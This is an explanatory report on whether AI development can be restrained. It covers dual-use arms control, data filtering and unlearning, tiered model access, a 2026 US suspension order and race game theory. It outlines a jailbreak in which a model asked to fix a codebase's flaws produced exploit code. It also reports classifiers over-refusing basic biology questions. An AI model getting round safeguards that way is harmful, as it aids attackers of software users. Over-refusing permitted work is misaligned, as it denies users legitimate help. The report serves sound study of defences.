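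The theory mainly concerns the third meaning of "infeasible", that the parties will not agree. It assumes two rival states, each afraid of what the other's inspectors will see. This is much less of a problem when a government inspects a company on its own territory, because it can compel access and would not use what it learns to plan an attack. A country's rules for its own developers could therefore work even where a treaty could not, although they would not restrain developers abroad.

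### Machine learning, layer by layer

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI internationally will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would have to examine their inner workings. They also expect states to refuse such inspections because AI will be part of so many weapons and products. Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence allows. They say elsewhere that technology does not determine whether states cooperate, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, a type they excluded from the study.

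As an illustration, they graded some of the excluded technologies, and rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. But they warn against reading much into the lack of treaties on these technologies, because states have had little to gain from limiting them. If governments came to fear frontier models as they fear nuclear war, the lack of past agreements on chips would be a poor guide to what they might sign.

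"AI" is too broad a category to grade as a whole. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper by an OpenAI employee, applies the theory separately to what goes into a model, the model itself, and the systems people build around it. The answers differ a lot between these layers.

It is hard to tell civilian from military use by looking at the chips, because the same type of processor can simulate the climate or a military campaign. Hickey notes that weapons in the field often need rugged, secure chips more than fast ones, so a purchase of the most advanced chips is some evidence that the buyer isn't putting them into missiles. But a military laboratory or an intelligence agency could use the same chips as a bank. He rates distinguishability as low to medium for compute, low for training data and very low for algorithms. He calls restrictions on compute a coarse tool because they hold back civilian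 and military work together.

A large training run uses a great deal of electricity and water and gives off heat, which Hickey thinks satellites and other sensors might detect. None of these signs would show whether the finished model is for medical or military use. This matters a lot for restraints that depend on a model's purpose, but very little for a rule against all training above a certain size, which would apply to hospitals and the army alike. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would still need to know how large a run was and whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers, which depends on how well they could track the chips. They would also have access to other people's secrets, so the problem of disclosure would remain.

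Narrow rules give up the least of machine learning's value, but they require the finest distinctions between permitted and forbidden work. A halt to frontier training would give up far more of that value, but the distinctions it required would be much cruder. The generality argument relies on the breadth of machine learning's uses to oppose a halt, and on the difficulty of separating harmful work from harmless work to oppose narrow rules. These two premises are seldom both at full strength against the same proposal.

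The more general a finished model is, the harder it is to tell whether it is meant for harmful or harmless work. Hickey contrasts general models with the machine learning in Aegis, an American missile-defence system, which can help to stop short-range and medium-range missiles but is poor at almost everything else. Deploying such a system gives a fair indication of a country's intentions. A language model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence reports, and one that plans deliveries can plan military supplies. Developers can adapt a model for a small fraction of the original training cost, and its weights fit in files small enough to copy without anyone noticing.

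He suggests treating conversion as a ratio. If an advance improves civilian performance by x per cent and military performance by y per cent, then the closer y/x is to 1, the harder it is to tell the two kinds of progress apart. In July 2024 he thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armed forces would need time to test them and retrain their staff. Those obstacles shrink as models improve. The ratio must already be near 1 for finding software flaws, the standard example of dual use.

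The best-known demonstration of fast conversion comes from chemistry. Researchers at a drug-discovery company, preparing for a Swiss conference on arms control, used their software to look for poisons instead of medicines. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described this as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. The software proposed 40,000 molecules in about six hours, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023). These included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. The team published a warning and, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports, briefed the White House science office.

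Judged by the four attributes, this is close to the worst case of dual use. An ordinary drug company's developers did the conversion on its own computers, and they finished before an inspector could have arrived. But nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily the software could be redirected, not that the molecules were toxic. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the experiment, add that chemists already know how to make the traditional nerve agents, so an attacker would find those easier than inventing a way to make a new one, which the treaty would also ban.

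The six-hour conversion covered only the work done on a computer. An attacker would still have to obtain ingredients and equipment, make the substance and deliver it, and each of these stages involves something physical that inspectors could find. A cyberattack may take place entirely on computers, so an ability to break into networks gives inspectors much less to look for than an ability to design poisons.

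Outside observers can also test what a model does. Hickey proposes that states examine one another's models through agreed evaluations, an arrangement based on the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member countries photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. Evaluations can measure an ability without revealing how a developer produced it, so they might reduce the problem of disclosure. However, they don't measure intentions. States would also hesitate to submit their military models, since the results could show an enemy where those models fail.

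Hickey rates how easily military applications can be told from civilian ones as medium for software and high for military hardware, and he concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. This is right for something like a missile-defence battery but doubtful for drones, which Vaynman and Volpe put in the "dead zone" for arms control because many military drones look just like civilian ones. Hickey acknowledges that an inspector who found an armed drone would also have trouble confirming which model it was running, because its owner could change the software after the inspector left.

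For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. States can often detect an attack even if they could not have detected the preparations, and a rule against attacking does not require anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors. But they can respond only after the damage is done. A government might accept that risk for propaganda or a single drone strike, but is unlikely to accept it for an engineered pandemic.

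## Removing a dangerous ability from a general model

A government that wants to act before an engineered pandemic happens could require developers to build models that can't help anyone cause one. Such a model would be good at biology but useless for making weapons. Similarly, a model could be good at programming but poor at breaking into computers. If developers can build models like these, the generality argument's premise that harmful abilities can't be separated from useful ones is false for those abilities, and society could remove them while keeping most of the value of a general model. The evidence so far is encouraging for biology but discouraging for computer security.

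### Abilities that rise together

A language model that beats its predecessor at mathematics usually beats it at law and programming too. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying quantities would account for the correlations among many test scores. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) applied it to public leaderboards, the larger covering 1,232 models, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in performance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The models in both studies are weak by today's standards, but forecasters still rely on this correlation when they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score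 and would mean little if abilities were not correlated.

Dangerous abilities seem to follow the pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this skill as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. At most, this means that nobody aimed the training at security, because the internet text used to train the model includes a great deal about hacking.

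Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. These are a company's claims about its own product, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, also found an improvement over earlier models. When its researchers directed the model to attack vulnerable networks, it could carry out multi-stage attacks, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' exercises.

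Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the jump in cyber skill came with a "striking leap" on many other benchmarks. The jump was probably not specific to one company's methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relays the observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

Still, abilities that are correlated may be separable. Pupils who do well in chemistry tend to do well in French, partly because good schools teach both, but a school that stopped teaching French would produce chemists who couldn't speak it. Developers trained most of the models in these comparisons on almost every kind of data. To find out whether abilities can be separated, researchers have to withhold the training data for one ability and test which others the model loses too.

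### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be unable to answer questions about it. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. The strict filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage of training and restored nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

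They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions were easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a harder test in which the model judged each answer separately. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in 53 academic subjects outside the biology group, in common sense about physical objects, or in reading comprehension.

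This is good evidence that filtering can remove a body of facts, but weaker evidence about weapons, because the questions test recall and an attacker would also need practical laboratory skill. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately kept the models mediocre, training them only until they reached 50% on the original question set and using the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments.

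Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that somebody supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An agent with a web browser could find the abstract itself, although the researchers point out that the person using the agent could too. They also see a use for this weakness, since a company could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only when a trusted user needed it.

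Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a page about something else may contain a few dangerous sentences that a model can learn from. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. They could not afford to train models large enough to have a dangerous ability worth measuring, so they removed medicine instead and tried to keep biology, the subject closest to it. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training software either ignored the model's errors on those tokens or also blanked out the tokens themselves.

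The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. After filtering, the largest scored at about chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. On medical questions that required free-form answers, models with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford also measured the damage by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. It would need about 7,000 times less to match the largest token-filtered model, and about 30 times less to match the largest document-filtered model. In their experiments, training data grew in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew roughly with the square of a model's size. A factor of 7,000 in compute is therefore a factor of about 84 in size. On medical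 text, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights performed about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million.

The gap grew with the size of the model. If that trend continued, filtering would work better on frontier models than it did in the laboratory. But frontier models have far more than 1.8 billion weights and can reason at length about whatever they do know, so the trend may not extend to them.

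Filtering also takes away the good uses of whatever it removes. The biology questions cover viral vectors, for example, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and a model that knew nothing about them would help those doctors less. In a general model this loss may be small, particularly if specialists can use another model. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

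### Confining knowledge to removable weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents only at a setting where more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A setting that flagged fewer documents would keep more harmless text but also let more dangerous text through.

Their alternative is to let the model read everything, but to confine what it learns from dangerous text to weights that the developer can delete. They call it selective gradient masking. Suppose that w_f is a small group of weights set aside for dangerous knowledge and w_r is all the rest. Training then treats each piece of text in one of three ways:

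- If the text has a "dangerous" label, the training step changes only w_f, which becomes w_f − η∇L, with the gradient taken over those weights alone. The rest, w_r, stay as they are.
- If the text has a "safe" label, the software sets w_f to zero for that step, so the model learns to manage without it.
- If the label is uncertain, all the weights change in the usual way.

When training ends, the developer sets w_f to zero for good.

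Unlike filtering, this method can remove some of what a model learns from dangerous text that nobody labelled. Shilov and colleagues found that such text mostly changed w_f, the weights set aside for dangerous material, presumably because those weights already held related material. In their first experiment, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, setting aside about 3% of the internal units in each layer for Spanish. When they deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, their method removed more of the language than filtering did, although it left the model slightly worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

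In a more realistic trial, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than either filter. It needed about 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general knowledge.

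The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024). Cloud and colleagues used only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to mark what a model with 0.7 billion weights should confine. The model's error ended up 0.182 higher on dangerous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary educational text. So a crude label can be enough to get a useful effect in a model of that size, though the model also got slightly worse on ordinary text.

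Unlike filtering, this method produces both the complete model and the safer one from a single training run, since the safer model is the complete one with w_f deleted. In principle, a company could sell the safer version to the public and the complete version to vetted laboratories.

### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from one they already have. Several methods, together called "unlearning," try to do this. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking on their unfiltered model with 6.9 billion weights. It adds small adjustments to several of the network's layers and trains them to leave the network's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On dangerous text, it trains them to make the activity perpendicular to what it was before (the dot product of the two is zero), so that later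 layers can't use it.

On the test questions alone, circuit breaking was about as good as filtering. It did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder test, and it had a similarly small effect on general ability. Unlike filtering, it also kept the model from answering questions about dangerous biology even when the answer was in the prompt. Using both methods together protected better than either alone, but none of the defenses tested withstood every attack.

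They also tried to replace the knowledge with falsehoods by having another model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors. This worked no better than filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Further training can undo some removals, sometimes even when its purpose is harmless, and it undoes unlearning much sooner than filtering. Rathi and Radford think this is because a trained model isn't organised so that one ability can be cut out neatly. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model never acquired it. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't control what people do with them.

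### Specialised knowledge and general skill

Most of these experiments removed a subject with its own literature, such as medicine or virology, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect helps explain their success. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had gone badly, and some filtered models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest the results differ because facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. They present this explanation as speculation, and it doesn't directly cover the ability to find flaws in software, which is neither a set of facts nor a tendency.

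A natural extension of their idea is that specialised knowledge is easier to remove than a general skill. The test with the abstract in the prompt supports this. Filtering removed the facts about dangerous biology, but the models could still read a passage and draw conclusions from it, a general skill they had learned from the rest of the training data.

Shilov and colleagues successfully removed a model's Spanish, which seems to count against the hypothesis because speaking a language is a skill. Spanish stories are full of words that never occur in English ones, so the text that teaches Spanish is easy to identify, and a model needs very little of it to write English. This suggests revising the hypothesis to say that developers can remove an ability to the extent that the material that teaches it differs from the material that teaches everything else. Whether the ability is considered knowledge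 or skill matters less.

Dangerous biology meets this standard much better than computer security does. People find security flaws by reading a program's code and working out what it would do with an input its author did not expect, and programmers fix ordinary mistakes the same way. If a developer filtered hacking manuals and reports of past attacks out of the training data, the model would probably learn fewer of the standard techniques. But if Anthropic is right about where Mythos Preview's skill came from, a model that was good enough at programming would rediscover many of them from the code.

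None of the experiments described here tested this directly. A fair test would train two large models on the same code, one of them without any security material, and compare how well they repaired software and how well they attacked it. Experiments on small models support the claim that knowledge can be removed, but the claim that a general skill can't be removed rests on one company's account of one model and on the plausible argument that attacking and debugging are much the same activity. This evidence makes a purely technical solution for cyber skill seem unlikely to work, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

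### One model under two levels of safeguards

A developer that cannot remove an ability can still control who uses it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

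Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added other safeguards around it. Small automated systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that look like help with a cyberattack. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. As a result, a hospital's programmer who asks for help with a security flaw may be refused, and a skilled attacker has to disguise a request much more carefully.

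Before release, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The company still expected that somebody eventually would.

Selling one model in two forms preserves far more of its benefits than withholding it. People can use Fable 5 for chemistry homework or accounting software, and defenders can use Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers do. But the dangerous ability remains in the weights of both, and only the safeguards stop Fable 5's users from accessing it. The arrangement also depends on the developer keeping the weights on servers it controls.

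### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government has not published the letter, but a US official told Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

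Anthropic shut off both models for everybody the same day because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because the order covered a French engineer living in Ohio but not an American living in Paris.

Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak. The company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

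Anthropic's later account, of 30 June, adds that researchers at Amazon had written the report that led to the order, and that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the same episode less favourably, as Amazon's researchers getting information about how to conduct a cyberattack. The exchange was both a request to repair code and a request for help with an attack, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to find it first, and often demonstrates an exploit to show that the flaw is real.

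Anthropic's strongest point is its claim that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. The government may have worried less about those particular flaws than about what else the technique might unlock. It is hard to say whether the order was an overreaction, because nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding look small.

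The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the most likely authority to be the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but applying one to all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented. Just Security also reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models.

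The order halted use of the model within hours, which counts against the claim that nobody can stop an AI system once it is in wide use, at least while a law-abiding company keeps the weights to itself. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had suspended general access to a model before. But the order was an extremely crude way to remove one dangerous ability. Anthropic put the number of people who had access to the model in the hundreds of millions, and nearly all of them lost it for reasons unrelated to what they were using it for.

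### Terms of return

The government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations on 26 June. This order makes sense if the main difficulty was identifying users, because Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were but not the nationality of everyone using Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

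In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and that programming tasks had become more restricted.

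For future models, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale would have given the two sides a more specific basis for their argument in June.

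*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

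### Who gets the stronger version

Anthropic has since turned its two levels of safeguards into a more elaborate system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, introduced in October:

| Tier | What users may do | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Respond to attacks, analyse malicious software, confirm that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
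| Red Team Access | Carry out authorised test attacks and develop exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Carry out authorised tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

With the tiers, Anthropic is trying to draw the line that the June dispute had blurred. Confirming a flaw belongs to the first tier and developing an exploit to the second, although the two can involve the same work. When the purpose of a request is unclear, Anthropic relies on evidence about the person making it. Individual applicants show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Testing firms can offer professional accreditation, and in-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, such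 as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

This is closer to how societies handle explosives or prescription drugs than to removing an ability from a model. The checks delay honest users. Anthropic aims to decide on the first tier within two days and on the second within two weeks, but high demand has been making second-tier reviews take longer. An approved user may still be dishonest or have their password stolen, which is presumably why the company requires strong login security and keeps records of use. The identity checks would not fully solve the problem of June either, since a driving licence, unlike a passport, usually doesn't show nationality.

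OpenAI has a similar programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models is becoming a competitive advantage in cybersecurity and AI companies now help decide which defenders get access. A small security firm that fails the checks must compete with firms that pass. The public has some reason to worry about two private companies holding this power, and about a government that can shape their decisions through unpublished letters.

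Tiered access also protects only against attackers who cannot get the same ability elsewhere. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Keeping a dangerous ability behind identity checks gives defenders time to repair their software, but only until a competitor offers the same ability without the checks.

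## Whether others carry on when one developer stops

According to the generality argument's premise about substitution, competitors can undermine both identity checks and a halt to training. People who rely on this premise assume that each developer does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, and that a halt by one developer hardly delays the technology. The first assumption depends heavily on how dangerous the developers believe the technology to be. The second is roughly right for a single company but less so for a whole country's industry.

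### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or continue. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B stops, developer A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not help, because each developer does better by breaking it.

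Suppose the two developers share the danger. A developer that races ahead alone may win the market, but it also risks a disaster that would ruin everyone, including itself, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If B continues, A still does better by continuing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither developer gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

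In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, A can expect 3p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from continuing. Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds, so a developer that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to show restraint should still continue. But anything that raises p, such as inspections or a record of kept promises, can make restraint the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is better even if A is certain that B will show restraint.

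Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives a hypothetical example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). Two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if your rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the one you would lead and the one your rival would lead. You should rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

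Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. If a government values extinction at 0, a world led by its own country at 1 and a world led by its rival at v, the world in which neither rushes can be valued at the midpoint of the last two, (1 + v)/2. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is higher if v is above about 0.11. On these numbers, the race is a stag hunt unless a government thinks living under its rival would be nearly as bad as extinction.

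Doubt about the danger changes the result much more. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% with rushing and 1% without it, restraint is better only if v is above 0.92, so even a mild preference for winning would justify racing. Carlsmith warns that a government or company that thinks the risk is imaginary may rush whatever the others do and may not even want a general slowdown. That would be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because there would be no agreement that both sides prefer.

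The breadth of machine learning makes winning more valuable, since the leader can sell to nearly every industry and help arm its government. How much of the danger the winner would bear depends on the type of harm. Extinction would affect the winner as much as anyone else, but the victims of an ordinary cyberattack mostly have no connection to the company whose model made it possible. For lesser harms, the payoff from continuing alone therefore probably stays closer to 4 than to 2.5, and the case for outside regulation is stronger.

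The payoffs also depend on costs. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slowing down would suit the leading companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which earns its money from the data centres that new models require, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

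### How much time one halt buys

Suppose the leading developer is d months ahead of its nearest rival, both advance at the same steady pace, and the leader stops for T months. The pause delays the frontier by T or d months, whichever is smaller. If T is less than d, the leader is still ahead when it resumes, so the frontier is T months later than it would have been. If T is more than d, the rival reaches the leader's old level after d months and continues from there, so a longer pause adds no further delay.

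Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If "a few" means three, a leading American company that stopped for good would delay the frontier by three months. If every American developer stopped, the delay would be six to 12 months. If a company that is not in the lead stopped, the frontier would not be delayed.

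This calculation assumes that the rival keeps its pace, but it may not. A company in second place can study the leader's products and publications, avoid the leader's failed experiments, and point to the leader's revenue when it asks investors for money. Once it catches up, it has to work out the next advances itself. Suppose the leader stops for a year and the rival moves at half its former speed after catching up. The rival needs three months to catch up and makes four and a half months' worth of progress in the remaining nine, so the frontier ends the year seven and a half months late instead of three. The figure of half is only an illustration, but if imitation was adding to the rival's speed, the delay can be longer than the time by which the rival trailed.

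A halt could also make rivals faster. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that while one company holds back, its competitors can release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. The delay would then be shorter than d. This seems unlikely to matter much in a halt of a few weeks, since few researchers would change employers over six weeks, but it could matter a lot in a halt of a year.

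The calculation also treats a halt as a stop to all of a developer's work, but Anthropic continued its smaller research projects when it postponed a large training run in November 2026. Amodei expected those projects to make up for part of the delay.

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer halts only for as long as it stays ahead, and "dropping out of the race" when it halts and lets others pass. A cautious developer can do either without anyone's permission, and neither gives a government more power. But burning a lead provides no more time than the lead itself, which may be very short if everyone is racing to get a lead to burn. A developer that drops out can put its resources into safety research and share the results, but the companies still in the race go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

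### Stopping together

A larger group of developers can gain more time, because the nearest rival outside the group is further behind. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such coordination within one country. A regulator that builds no AI itself could require each company to show that its next model is safe, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. Companies would have to share their secrets only with the regulator, not with competitors.

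Rival countries lack a neutral body of this kind. If the United States had to explain its next model to inspectors from an international agency, some of whom might work for China, it would expect its methods to leak. Countries may therefore find it easier to agree that everybody stops than to agree on who may start again. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a good agreement needs a procedure for approving further development and for continuing research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. He expects any halt to be imperfect and temporary, so the time is wasted unless somebody uses it to make the next models safer.

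His estimate of how long a halt could last depends on how quickly a developer that evades it could catch up. According to 2024 research he cites, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a little over three halvings, so it would catch up with a leader that had stopped after just over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about four and a half years. The research gives a range of five to 14 months for the halving time, so the first figure could be anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. Progress might also slow during a halt, because researchers need compute for their experiments, or speed up if AI systems took over the research.

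Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, mainly by controlling compute, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He thinks the first years would be the most useful for safety research. His view is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint is infeasible, but it also gives little support for a permanent ban.

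Carlsmith also asks whether a halt would be worthwhile, since delaying safe superintelligence would delay any cures and protections it might bring. He puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year for humanity. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a further year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. That seems easy to achieve at first and harder later, as the simplest safety work gets done. A badly designed halt could do harm in other ways, and he worries most that enforcing one worldwide might concentrate power in a single government or project. He also objects to unwisely conceding ground to authoritarian states.

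Fear of a rival's lead might be easier to reduce than the lead itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. "Restraint" here means not using AI in this way, rather than slowing its development. They mainly want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gets too far ahead, but they note that the same fear could lead governments to develop AI recklessly to keep up.

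Public promises by the United States may be too weak on their own, because AI might make it so powerful that no penalty for breaking its word would matter, and because its intentions might change with its leaders. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make an attack on another country's sovereignty difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist. They think reassurance is hard if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if rivals are unsure, because it then only has to make them somewhat less afraid.

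In the stag hunt, such a promise would raise a developer's payoff from restraining while its rival continues. If that payoff rose from 1 to 1.5, stopping would become the better choice once the developer was 50% confident of its rival's restraint, instead of 67%. The promise could help even if developers only partly believed it.

### What companies stopped in 2026

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. No leading developer stopped. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for other developers.

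Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first of these halts, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes the one in September. Anthropic announced in a post on 31 August that it had paused training environments. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

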